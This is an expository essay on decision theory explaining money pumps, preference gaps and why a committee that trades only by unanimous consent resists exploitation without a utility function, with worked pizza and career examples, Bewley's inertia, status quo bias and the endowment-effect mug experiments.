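# How committees and markets can resist money pumps without having a utility function

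## What are a utility function, a preference gap and a money pump?

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, through choices its preferences allow, to something worse than it could have had. A utility function assigns each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. A standard argument holds that any agent whose preferences fit no utility function can be money-pumped. Financial markets are the usual example of something nobody can exploit for free money, yet Wentworth (2019) pointed out in *Why Subagents?*, a blog post on the theory of agents, that a market as a whole does not in general have a utility function. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent, meaning a single imagined consumer whose choices would reproduce the market's total demand. Wentworth recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023)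 that his interest began with the question of what utility function the world's financial markets have if nobody can exploit them.

### Preferences and numbers

Formal work on preference usually starts from one relation, "at least as preferred as", and defines the others in terms of it. An agent's attitude toward two options A and B depends only on whether A is at least as preferred as B and whether B is at least as preferred as A.

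| Is A at least as preferred as B? | Is B at least as preferred as A? | Attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | strict preference for A |
| no | yes | strict preference for B |
| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | preference gap |

Preferences are complete when no pair of options falls in the last row, so the agent always prefers one option or is exactly indifferent. They are transitive when, if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. Everyday choices often don't require complete preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, someone choosing among five objects knows that she prefers one of them to the other four, so she can choose without ranking those four. But an agent can have complete preferences without storing a full ranking in her head. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, compares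 such an agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum on request without storing the answers.

A utility function needs both properties. Write u(A) for the number on A, and let u(A) ≥ u(B) hold exactly when A is at least as preferred as B. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the preferences behind the numbers can have no gaps. The order of numbers is transitive, so the preferences must be too. With finitely many options the converse also holds: give each option a score equal to the number of options it is at least as preferred as, and the scores are a utility function. (Infinite sets of options can cause trouble. Someone who always takes the bundle with more bread, however slight the difference, and looks at the wine only to break ties has complete and transitive preferences, but by a result of Gérard Debreu's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's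 *Notes to Preferences* reports, no standard utility function represents them.)

The numbers in a utility function only rank options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a consumer who takes 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges would have cost no more. Any function that gives the first bundle a higher number can represent this choice, and the number need not measure a sensation.

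An *expected*-utility function ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. To have one, preferences must meet two further conditions: independence (mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change their order) and continuity (roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else). Gustafsson's book defends all four conditions with money pumps or something close to them. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they are also in doubt if his case for completeness fails.

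### Telling a gap from indifference

Indifference and a preference gap look much the same from the outside. In both cases, the agent prefers neither option and might toss a coin if pressed. The small-improvement test distinguishes them.

The best-known example is Joseph Raz's. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better to her. If she were indifferent between the two, then by transitivity she would prefer law plus one dollar to the clarinet, because she prefers law plus a dollar to law alone. But a dollar doesn't seem enough to settle the choice. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she was never indifferent and has a preference gap.

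No set of numbers can represent her preferences. The legal and clarinet careers would need equal numbers, since a higher number for one would mean she prefers it. But the sweetened legal career needs a higher number than the plain one, so its number would also be higher than the clarinet career's, even though she doesn't prefer it to the clarinet career.

The test is older than Raz's 1986 version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry, Leonard Savage hinted at it for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a form of it in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers still disagree about what the test shows about *value*. One career might be better without the person being able to tell, or "better" might be vague here in the way that "bald" is. Ruth Chang holds that the careers can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being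 on a par. A discussion of money pumps can leave most of this open, since a pump depends on what an agent would choose and not on what is good. It still matters, though, whether a complete ranking lies behind a gap. If one does, and the agent would find it with more reflection, then the agent has a utility function that it has not worked out yet. Other gaps could close in several ways, or in none, and these make the puzzle about markets hard.

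Gustafsson observes that if we took an agent with a utility function and relabelled every indifference as a preference gap, the agent would be no more exploitable than before. He therefore stipulates that a real gap must remain after at least some small improvements or worsenings to one of the options, such as an added dollar.

### The classic pump

The original money pump exploits preferences that run in a circle, not preference gaps. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first worked example in 1955. Gustafsson retells their example with prices added.

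A candidate for a university post has been offered contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. When the salaries are close, the candidate chooses by prestige, so he prefers A to B and B to C. The salary difference between A and C is large enough to outweigh prestige, so he prefers C to A. He therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now holds his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

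No utility function could describe this candidate, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). The pump works only if each swap is worth some fee to him, however much he has already paid. This assumption is plausible for small fees, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this way of combining two kinds of preference "far from uncontroversial".

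Groups can fall into such a circle without a single confused member. Suppose that one member of a committee ranks the contracts A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A committee that decided by majority, one swap at a time, could lose the $60 just as the candidate did. (The committee in Wentworth's argument requires unanimity, which changes the picture completely.)

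The classic money pump proves less than people often think. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that it covers cycles of strict preference but not other failures of transitivity. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. Her preferences are intransitive, because she is indifferent at each small step but not between one lump and three. Yet they contain no cycle of strict preferences, and the dean's scheme gives her no reason to pay at the steps where she is indifferent. The person with the two careers has no cycle either. So immunity to the classic pump shows only that an agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. A utility function also requires full transitivity and completeness, and the argument about committees concerns agents that have no such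 cycles but don't meet these further requirements.

### Reading a decision tree

The candidate looks foolish partly because he never thinks ahead. To see whether foresight would save him, decision theorists draw the offers as a tree. Each node is an offer, one branch leads on from accepting it and another from refusing it, and every path ends in what the agent finally holds. The dean's three offers look like this:

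```
Offer 1 --accept--> Offer 2 --accept--> Offer 3 --accept--> A, $60 paid
   |                   |                   |
 refuse              refuse              refuse
   |                   |                   |
   A              C, $20 paid         B, $40 paid
```

The possible histories run from left to right. To find out what a far-sighted agent would do, we start at the right and work back, a method called backward induction. At the third offer the candidate would accept, since he prefers A to B by more than the fee. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A after paying $60, while refusing it means keeping C after paying $20. He prefers C to A, so he would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and paying $20 for C, and he pays. Because he looks ahead, he avoids the money pump and stops with a contract he likes better than the one he started with.

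Gustafsson grants this and answers with a different tree, which he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. This time the dean begins by asking for $20 and offering nothing in return. If the candidate pays, he keeps A and the meeting ends. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B for A at no charge, and if he refuses that too, C for A at no charge. The candidate again reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C. At the second he would see that refusing leads to C, and since he prefers B to C, he would take B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means ending with B, and he prefers A less $20 to B. So he pays to keep a contract he already had, even though he foresees every offer.

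It matters that he can see the whole tree, because an agent who loses money to someone better informed may have nothing wrong with its preferences. Whether anyone will ever meet such a dean matters much less, because Gustafsson's claim is about the structure of the preferences, and a possible dean is enough to support it. Someone who only wants to predict how real committees or markets behave may care much more about how often such deans turn up.

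### Compelled or permitted, lost or missed

In that second tree, the candidate's preferences require him to take the step that costs him money. Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* when rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. A pump is *non-forcing* when rationality permits the agent to go along at every step, but at least one step is optional.

The two careers give a simple case of the second kind. Suppose the person has the lawyer's job. Someone offers to swap it for the clarinettist's job, and then to swap that for the lawyer's job less one dollar. She has no preference against either swap, and if she happens to accept both, she ends up with her original job and one dollar less. But she can refuse either swap without acting against any of her preferences, and if she stops after the first, the would-be exploiter has traded one job for another and earned nothing. Gustafsson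 himself thinks non-forcing pumps are implausible as schemes of exploitation. He also argues that, given some further principles about planning, there is a forcing pump against preference gaps. Most objections to his argument are to those principles.

A sure loss leaves the agent worse off than if it had kept what it already held, as when the candidate had A and finished with A less $20. A missed sure gain means ending with one option when a plainly better one was within reach. Every sure loss involves a missed sure gain, since the agent could have kept its original holding, but the reverse does not hold. Someone who turns down every swap, for example, cannot be made to lose money through trading, but she will also turn down her present job with a dollar added, and no utility function that values the dollar can account for that.

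The observation that nobody can pump money out of a market concerns only losses. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who defends the link between good optimisation and efficiency concedes that "you can't pump money out" is not enough for a utility function unless the system also "doesn't pass up free money".

The debate depends on these two distinctions. If an agent is defective only when its preferences compel it to take a sure loss, then a committee that acts by unanimous consent is not defective, even though it has preference gaps. Its defenders have much more to explain if an agent is also defective when its preferences merely permit a sure loss, or when it passes up a sure gain.

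## Why can a committee that decides by unanimity not be money-pumped?

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth considers agents that have no cycles of strict preference but may not have a utility function either. His main example is a committee whose members each have a utility function, and which trades only when no member objects. Such a committee never trades in a circle, but it can have preference gaps that no single utility function fits. Wentworth also claims that any agent with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences makes the same choices as some committee of this kind, whose members he calls subagents. If he is right, we can model a system as a committee when we know only that it is hard to exploit, but we would need to know more to model it as a single utility maximiser.

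### Two people and five pizzas

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell imagine themselves sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about the three toppings in between.

| Pizza | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

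They already have one pizza, and from time to time someone offers to replace it with another. The pizza they hold when an offer arrives is the status quo. Under their veto rule, they swap only if the new pizza makes neither worse off and at least one better off. Their utilities determine their answer to every possible offer.

| Holding | Offered cheese | Offered mushroom | Offered pepperoni | Offered anchovy | Offered sausage |
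| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | – | swap | swap | swap | swap |
| Mushroom | both refuse | – | swap | John vetoes | swap |
| Pepperoni | both refuse | both refuse | – | John vetoes | swap |
| Anchovy | both refuse | David vetoes | David vetoes | – | swap |
| Sausage | both refuse | both refuse | both refuse | both refuse | – |

John and David agree about eight of the ten pairs of pizzas. They disagree about anchovy versus mushroom and anchovy versus pepperoni, so in those two pairs they keep whichever pizza they have.

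No utility function fits these answers. The committee has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so all three would need the same number. But both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so pepperoni would need a higher number than mushroom. Pepperoni plays the same role as the extra dollar in Raz's example of the two careers. It is an improvement on mushroom, but the committee still doesn't prefer it to anchovy.

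Wentworth's original example in 2019 had only four pizzas: plain cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, and one with both toppings. One member wanted pepperoni and the other wanted mushrooms, so the committee would not trade either single topping for the other. This example is weaker than it looks, because if we give cheese 0, each single topping 1 and the combination 2, the committee always prefers the pizza with the higher number. The committee differs from an ordinary utility maximiser only in turning down free swaps between the two single-topping pizzas. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, counting "no preference" as a tie yields a utility function unless the options include a triple where one option beats another and a third is ranked against neither, like mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with such a triple strongly incomplete.

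### Why no series of trades ends in a sure loss

The proof that this committee is safe takes a few lines. Let the members have utility functions u₁, …, uₙ, and let W(x) be the sum of their utilities from holding x:

W(x) = u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)

If the committee swaps x for y, then uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every member i, and the inequality is strict for at least one member. Adding up the inequalities gives W(y) > W(x), so W rises with every trade the committee accepts.

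Suppose a trader could lead the committee, through trades it accepts, from x to x minus a fee. Every member values money, so every member's utility would be lower at the end than at the start, and so would W. But W rises with each trade the committee accepts, so no such trader can exist. For the same reason, the committee can never return to a pizza it has given up. With the five pizzas, it can make at most three trades, from cheese to mushroom to pepperoni to sausage.

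The veto rule also protects each member individually. No accepted trade lowers anyone's utility, so no member ends a series of trades worse off than she started.

It helps to watch a pump fail. Suppose that a trader tries on John and David the scheme that could cost the person with the two careers a dollar, offering anchovy for their mushroom pizza and then mushroom less a dollar for the anchovy. John vetoes the first swap, and the trader earns nothing. Had the pair started with anchovy, David would have vetoed the swap to mushroom. The committee's safety comes from these refusals, not from the preference gaps as such. An agent that has the same gaps but tosses a coin whenever it has no preference might accept both offers. (It is a further question whether the refusals express a preference for keeping what one has, or only a rule about who may block a trade.)

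The trader can still make money by selling the committee something its members want. If John and David both think swapping mushroom for pepperoni is worth a dollar, they will pay the dollar, but they will get a pizza they both prefer.

So far, the members have judged each offer as though it were the last, but *Why Not Subagents?* points out that they may have reason to look ahead. If vegetarians are about to offer sausage for mushroom, John and David may want to trade their pepperoni down to mushroom first. Foresight also led the candidate in Gustafsson's tree to pay the dean $20 for a contract he already had.

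Foresight does not lead the committee to pay, provided that each member can see the whole tree and the committee can always refuse. Suppose the committee holds x before the last offer. It accepts only if neither member loses by it, so it ends with something at least as good as x for both. One offer earlier, refusing therefore leads to a result at least as good for both as what they then hold. They accept that offer only if the result is better than refusing for one of them and no worse for the other. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer. If someone demands $20 before making any offers, as the dean did, John and David have no reason to pay, because refusing leads to a result at least as good for both as the pizza they have.

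### What the proof assumes

The proof needs the same members throughout because it adds up the same utilities from the first trade to the last. Suppose that David decides alone on Mondays and John decides alone on Tuesdays, and that they start with a mushroom pizza. On Monday David pays a dollar to swap it for anchovy, and on Tuesday John pays a dollar to swap back. They end up with the pizza they started with and $2 less, and the trader can do the same next week. A change in John's tastes overnight would cause the same problem, even if the members stayed the same.

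The members must also value the money. If neither of them cares about the budget that covers the fees, they will approve any upgrade at any price, and an outsider who does care about it will see them as very easy to exploit.

Finally, the proof assumes that everyone knows what each trade will bring. If trades were gambles, a member could approve one and lose through bad luck rather than exploitation, so the proof would need a definition of exploitation that covers chance. Wentworth conjectured in 2019 that something like his argument holds for committees whose members each have beliefs as well as a utility function, but he had not begun to work on it and called it "a wide-open problem".

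### Why the sum is not the committee's utility function

The sum W is not a utility function for the committee, even though it assigns a number to every pizza and rises with every trade. The sums are 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage. An agent with W as its utility function would swap mushroom for anchovy, and anchovy for pepperoni, but John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second.

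Wentworth calls a function like W a *weak* utility function. It gives y a higher number than x whenever the agent prefers y to x, but a higher number doesn't imply a preference. So every trade the committee makes raises W, but the committee also refuses many trades that would raise it.

When an agent's preferences have gaps, more than one ranking is consistent with them. Wentworth constructs these rankings by topological sorting, which lists the options so that each comes after everything the agent likes less, then numbers them by position. For the five pizzas, cheese must come first, sausage last, and mushroom somewhere before pepperoni. Anchovy can go before, between or after mushroom and pepperoni, so there are three possible lists. Each is a completion, meaning a complete ranking that keeps every existing preference and fills in the gaps.

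Weighted sums of the members' utilities produce all three lists. Let w be the weight on David's utility and 1 − w the weight on John's. Anchovy ranks below mushroom if w is less than 1/3, between mushroom and pepperoni if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and above pepperoni if w is more than 2/3. The proof that the committee can't be money-pumped works for any positive weights. The committee's trades are compatible with all of them, so someone who watched John and David trade for years could not tell how much David's wishes count relative to John's.

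Economists call such a function a "Richter-Peleg representation", though Wentworth knew of no standard name for it. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, use the term for a function that assigns a higher number to the strictly preferred of two options and equal numbers when there is indifference. They repeat Mukul Majumdar and Amartya Sen's 1976 warning that nobody can reconstruct the preferences from the function, because equal numbers may mean either indifference or a preference gap. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had used the same kind of one-way function for lotteries.

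A weak utility function is still useful for choosing from a menu. The option with the highest number is always maximal, meaning that no other available option is strictly preferred to it. If John and David had no pizza yet and had to pick mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, they could choose pepperoni because it has the highest sum of their utilities, and there would be no other pizza that both of them liked better. The function is less useful once they already have a pizza. Wentworth objects that it treats the committee's preference between mushroom and anchovy as unknown, as if more observation might reveal it. But the two members' utilities already determine that the committee will keep whichever of the two it has.

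### What goes wrong under majority rule

Each member of the three-person committee that could lose $60 by majority vote had orderly preferences. If we score each member's favourite of the dean's three contracts 2, the next 1 and the last 0, we can see which step of the safety proof fails for this committee.

| Swap | Member ranking A, B, C | Member ranking B, C, A | Member ranking C, A, B | Change in the sum |
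| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A for C | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| C for B | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| B for A | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |

In each swap, two members gain and outvote the third, who loses as much as they gain together. The swap therefore leaves the sum of their scores unchanged, and the fee lowers it. After three swaps, every member is back at her original score, but the committee has paid three fees. Under the veto rule, the same members would reject all three swaps, because the member who loses from each one would block it.

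Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a committee has ten members and ten options, and each member's ranking starts one place further along the list than the previous member's and wraps around at the end, as the rankings of the three contracts do. Nine of the ten members then prefer each option to the next one on the list, and nine prefer the last option to the first. Even if every swap required 90 per cent support, a trader could still move this committee through all ten options and back to the one it started with.

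A committee can avoid cycles without unanimity. If every swap requires the consent of one particular member, and she is never indifferent between two options, her utility rises with each swap, so no cycle can form. But the other members may lose on every swap. Only a rule that gives each member a veto guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than she started.

### Every preference without cycles fits some committee

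Wentworth's converse goes from an agent's preferences to a committee. An arrow runs from x to y whenever the agent prefers y to x, and the agent also counts as preferring to x any option it can reach from x by following several arrows in a row. If there are finitely many options and the arrows never lead back to their starting point, there is a committee that prefers y to x exactly when the agent does.

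The career example shows how to build such a committee. The person prefers law plus a dollar to law, and has no preference between either of these and the clarinet. One member ranks the clarinet first, law plus a dollar second and law third. The other ranks law plus a dollar first, law second and the clarinet third. They agree only that the extra dollar improves the legal career, so when they decide by unanimity they have exactly her preferences. David and John's rankings follow the same pattern, with David placing anchovy above pepperoni and mushroom and John placing it below both.

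The general construction repeats this for every gap. Suppose the agent has no preference between x and y. No path of arrows leads from one to the other, so adding an arrow from x to y cannot create a cycle, and topological sorting then gives a completion with y above x. Adding the opposite arrow gives a completion with x above y. For each gap, the committee includes one member with each of these rankings. Every member's ranking contains all the agent's original preferences, so the committee is unanimous about them. At least two members disagree about each gap, so the committee refuses to trade in either direction.

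This method may use many more members than necessary. The minimum number is the order dimension of the preferences, a concept Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941. The preferences over the five pizzas have order dimension 2, so two members are enough. Complete preferences with no ties have order dimension 1 and need only one member.

The committee can need many members. Suppose an agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when it has all the same toppings and at least one more. Its options are ten pizzas with a single topping each, and ten pizzas that each lack one of the ten toppings. The agent has no preference between the pizza with only anchovy and the pizza with everything but anchovy, so some member must rank only-anchovy above all-but-anchovy. The same goes for each of the other toppings. But no member can do this for two toppings. Every member must rank all-but-anchovy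 above only-mushroom, and all-but-mushroom above only-anchovy, because the agent has those preferences. A member who also ranked only-anchovy above all-but-anchovy, and only-mushroom above all-but-mushroom, would have a cycle. This agent therefore needs a committee of ten. With infinitely many options, a finite committee may not be enough.

Edward Szpilrajn proved that a completion exists for infinite sets. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes his theorem and a recent result by Candeal, which uses order dimension to show when several utility functions together can represent a finite set of preferences.

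The coffee drinker has no cycle of strict preferences, yet no committee has exactly her preferences. She is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three. If every committee member shared those indifferences, every member would also be indifferent between one lump and three, and she is not. Gorno and Monteiro rule out preferences like hers with a condition called strong acyclicity, which says that no loop of "at least as preferred" comparisons may contain a strict preference. When there are finitely many options, preferences have a weak utility function exactly when they meet this condition. The converse for agents who are sometimes indifferent also requires strong acyclicity.

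Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extended the converse to lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds. Their theorem covers preferences that are transitive but perhaps incomplete, and that satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity. If the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does, then there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as preferred as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, interprets this as unanimity among complete preferences. He also shows that for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, the result holds whenever the set of prizes is countable and can fail when it is not. Manolo (2002), in *Expected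 Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a draft with almost the same abstract as the 2004 paper, traces the idea to a 1944 remark by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The draft also proves that a suitably weighted sum of the members' utilities is again a weak utility function, even if the committee is infinite. The safety proof therefore carries over to trades in lotteries. The theorem doesn't settle Wentworth's conjecture about uncertainty, because it assumes independence rather than deriving it from the agent's being unexploitable, and because all the committee's members accept the same odds.

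### Behaving like a committee and being one

The converse describes which swaps an agent accepts, but not what goes on inside it. *Why Subagents?* nevertheless uses it to argue that human choices, which look path-dependent, probably approximate those of a committee, and that this gives a theoretical basis for the old idea that a person contains several subagents with competing wants. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, doubted this step in a reply to the post. He objected that people who say the mind consists of subagents mean something more substantial than that its preferences have gaps and no cycles. He also worried that representation theorems prove too much, because calling something a utility maximiser tells us little about it if everything can count as having a utility function.

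Wentworth answered that the absence of cycles is a demanding condition. He compared it to the fact that dragging an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy along every route, which is not true of most imaginable fields. Counting patterns of preference supports him. With five options there are ten pairs, and for each pair an agent may prefer one option, prefer the other, or have no preference. That makes 59,049 possible patterns, of which 29,281, or about half, contain no cycle. With ten options, only about one pattern in 700 has no cycle. An agent with many options and no cycles is therefore unusual, so saying that it behaves like a committee rules out a great deal.

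This deals with the worry about triviality, but an unusual pattern of behaviour can still have many causes. A single person might refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy because she has never tasted anchovy, or because comparing them is too much trouble. A vending machine programmed with the swap table would give all of John and David's answers without any internal disagreement. Even the candidate with cyclic preferences could pass for a committee if he listed the contracts he had given up and refused to take any of them back, provided we count the list as part of what he holds.

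You can't tell from the committee's choices how many members it has, either. Suppose a third person joins John and David, and she ranks the pizzas from worst to best as cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage. She agrees with every preference that John and David share, so John or David already vetoes any swap that she would veto. The committee of three therefore makes exactly the same trades as the committee of two.

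Wentworth also replied with an argument about how systems with these preferences come to exist. If a system consists of subagents with vetoes, changing one subagent's preferences produces another committee without cycles. In a system built some other way, he argued, most small changes to its choices would introduce a cycle, and it would start to waste resources. Evolution can therefore try many committee designs safely. He conjectured that systems will generally not evolve to behave like committees unless they are structured like committees.

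The argument has some force for actual committees, since the safety proof holds whatever the members want. It is much weaker for brains. Wentworth offered no model of how such a structure would evolve and no evidence from any organism, and a species can tolerate some wasteful choices if opportunities to exploit them are rare. In the same discussion, he accepted that the protection comes mostly from the unanimity rule and that having subagents does little by itself. A mind could contain many subagents that settle disputes by majority or by letting the strongest one decide, and the converse gives no reason to expect vetoes instead.

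To predict which offers an agent will accept tomorrow, it may not matter whether the agent is a real committee or a single person with the same preference gaps. But a committee can lose a member, and its choices can then change. If John goes home, David will swap the pepperoni for anchovy. Real members can also make agreements with each other, and by 2023 Wentworth had concluded that such agreements would give the committee a utility function after all.

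## Is keeping what one has a preference or a veto?

When John and David refuse to trade their mushroom pizza for anchovy, neither has a preference for keeping what he has. John refuses only because he likes mushroom better, and David would rather have the anchovy. Suppose the waiter is about to replace their mushroom pizza with anchovy by mistake, but will check the order for a small fee from their joint money. Someone who preferred to keep whatever she held would pay a little to prevent the change. John and David won't pay, because David welcomes the mistake and vetoes the fee.

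When a single person has a preference gap, there is no David to explain why she keeps what she has. If she would refuse to swap law for the clarinet, or the reverse, she may be attached to what she has, dislike the trouble of changing, or follow a rule for cases she can't decide. The safety proof works only if she keeps what she has, but this doesn't follow from the definition of a preference gap.

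### Bewley's inertia assumption

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, makes "keep what you hold" an assumption in its own right. He wanted to make precise Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where we know the odds, and uncertainty, where we don't. His agent has a whole set Π of probability distributions, and prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher expected utility under all of them:

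E_π[u(x)] > E_π[u(y)] for every π in Π

The inertia assumption adds that the agent leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it.

A ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow. An agent who cares only about expected money has two forecasts, which put the chance of rain at 40 per cent and 60 per cent.

| Option | Value at 40 per cent | Value at 60 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 in cash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
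| Ticket | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Ticket and 50 cents | $4.50 | $6.50 |
| $4.50 in cash | $4.50 | $4.50 |

If she has $5, she won't swap it for the ticket, even if she also gets 50 cents, and if she has the ticket, she won't sell it for $5. The two forecasts play the same role as David and John, since she refuses any trade that looks bad by either forecast's odds.

Without inertia, she might swap the $5 for the ticket and then the ticket for $4.50, losing 50 cents whatever the weather. Inertia rules out both swaps. Bewley concludes that the usual money-pump argument against incomplete preferences fails if the agent has inertia.

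He calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", but doesn't claim that rationality requires it. He thinks it would be equally rational to move to an option that one can't compare with the status quo. His main version of the assumption covers only surprise offers. When the agent foresees the offers, she stays safe by choosing a plan that no other plan beats under every probability.

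One of his examples shows that inertia can hurt someone who plans carelessly. A man borrows against a future income of 3 or 5 units, and thinks the chance of the low income is somewhere between 1/6 and 1/3. His plan is sensible except that it ignores a small chance that someone will offer him insurance before the income arrives. When the offer comes, buying looks like a mistake if the chance of the low income is 1/6, so he sticks to his plan. But if he had borrowed slightly more at the start, intending to buy a little insurance if he could, his prospects would have been better at every probability in his range.

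Caution about the odds doesn't produce inertia by itself. Another cautious agent might value everything by its worst forecast, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989. Her preferences are complete, and she values the ticket at $4 whether or not she owns it, so she would sell it for $5. Bewley's agent would sell only for more than $6.

In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022) study a stricter rule than Bewley's, under which an agent leaves the status quo only if the worst forecast for the new option beats the best forecast for the old one. With the two forecasts above, this agent would refuse to exchange her ticket for the same ticket and a free dollar, because the new option is worth $5 at worst and the old one $6 at best. So a habit of keeping what one has can be much stronger than protection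 against money pumps requires.

### Criteria that must all approve

Bewley assumes inertia, whereas Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, derive something like it from axioms about choice. Their theory covers what a person would pick from each menu, both when she holds one of the items and when she holds none. Under the central axiom, if she would pick y from a menu while holding x, she would pick only y from that menu while holding y. Other axioms keep her choices consistent between larger and smaller menus, and between menus with and without a status quo.

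With finitely many options, someone who satisfies the axioms behaves as if she scored each option on several criteria and gave it an overall score that rises with each of them. When she holds something, she considers only the options that are at least as good as it on every criterion and better on at least one. If there are any, she takes the one with the highest overall score. Otherwise, she keeps what she has. When she holds nothing, she takes the option with the highest overall score.

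This is the veto rule with an overall score added. Let David's and John's utilities be the criteria and their sum the overall score. If they hold mushroom, they refuse anchovy. But if they have no pizza and must choose between the two, they take anchovy, because its sum is 4 and mushroom's is 3. They have a complete ranking until they own a pizza, after which either of them can veto a swap. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) describes choice of this general kind as utility maximisation under a psychological constraint that comes from what one already owns. On that account, a person may refuse a swap even though her underlying ranking is complete.

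The economist Michael Mandler treats the gaps in a person's preferences as real. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), he argues that fixed but incomplete preferences can explain why she refuses to trade away what she has, and that refusing is then in her interest. Behavioural economists usually let her preferences change with her possessions instead. Mandler objects that this turns her into a different agent each time she acquires something, so we can't say whether a trade made her better off, because the person before it and the person after it judge by different standards.

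John and David's refusals show that it is misleading to read a preference into every choice. They keep mushroom when someone offers anchovy, they keep anchovy when someone offers pepperoni, and they give up mushroom for pepperoni. If each choice revealed a preference, they would prefer mushroom to anchovy, anchovy to pepperoni, and pepperoni to mushroom, which is a cycle like the job candidate's. But no trader can profit from it, because two of its three steps are refusals. Mandler defends such intransitive choices as rational in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), he argues that agents can always protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless something unambiguously better is available.

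Keeping what one has does protect against money pumps, but it isn't the only rule that does. The *Introduction* to the same book also mentions taking the safest option, as the agent who judged her ticket by its worst forecast did. She can't be led to a sure loss either, since every trade she accepts raises her worst-case value.

### A cost of switching

Donald Hobson, commenting on Wentworth's 2019 post, suggested a simpler reading. The agent may have an ordinary utility function with a term for consistency over time, so it wants the pizza in front of it to stay the same. *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) develops a similar idea, in which an agent picks the option with the highest utility after subtracting a cost of switching.

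This works for the five pizzas. If cheese is worth 0, mushroom 2, anchovy 3, pepperoni 4 and sausage 6, and the agent swaps only when it gains more than 1.5, it gives the same answer as John and David to all twenty possible offers. For example, it trades mushroom for pepperoni, a gain of 2, but refuses every swap between anchovy and either of those two.

One way to tell a veto from a switching cost is to offer the pair their own mushroom pizza plus a dollar each. They accept, since both gain. The agent with the switching cost refuses the same offer if the dollar is worth less than 1.5 to it. A veto blocks only trades that make someone worse off, while a fixed switching cost also blocks every small improvement. If the cost varied from swap to swap so that it matched the vetoes exactly, it would only be a list of the trades the pair refuses.

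### The mug trades

The best-known evidence that people hold on to what they have comes from Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler's 1990 paper *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In one experiment, they gave mugs to 22 of the 44 students in a Cornell University class and let the students trade. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the mugs should have changed hands. Between one and four did in each of the four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The same students had traded tokens with fixed cash values about as often as theory predicts, so they understood how the market worked.

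A preference gap could produce these prices. Suppose a student is sure that a mug is worth between $2.50 and $5.25 to her, but can't narrow it down further. If she keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative, she buys only below $2.50 and sells only above $5.25.

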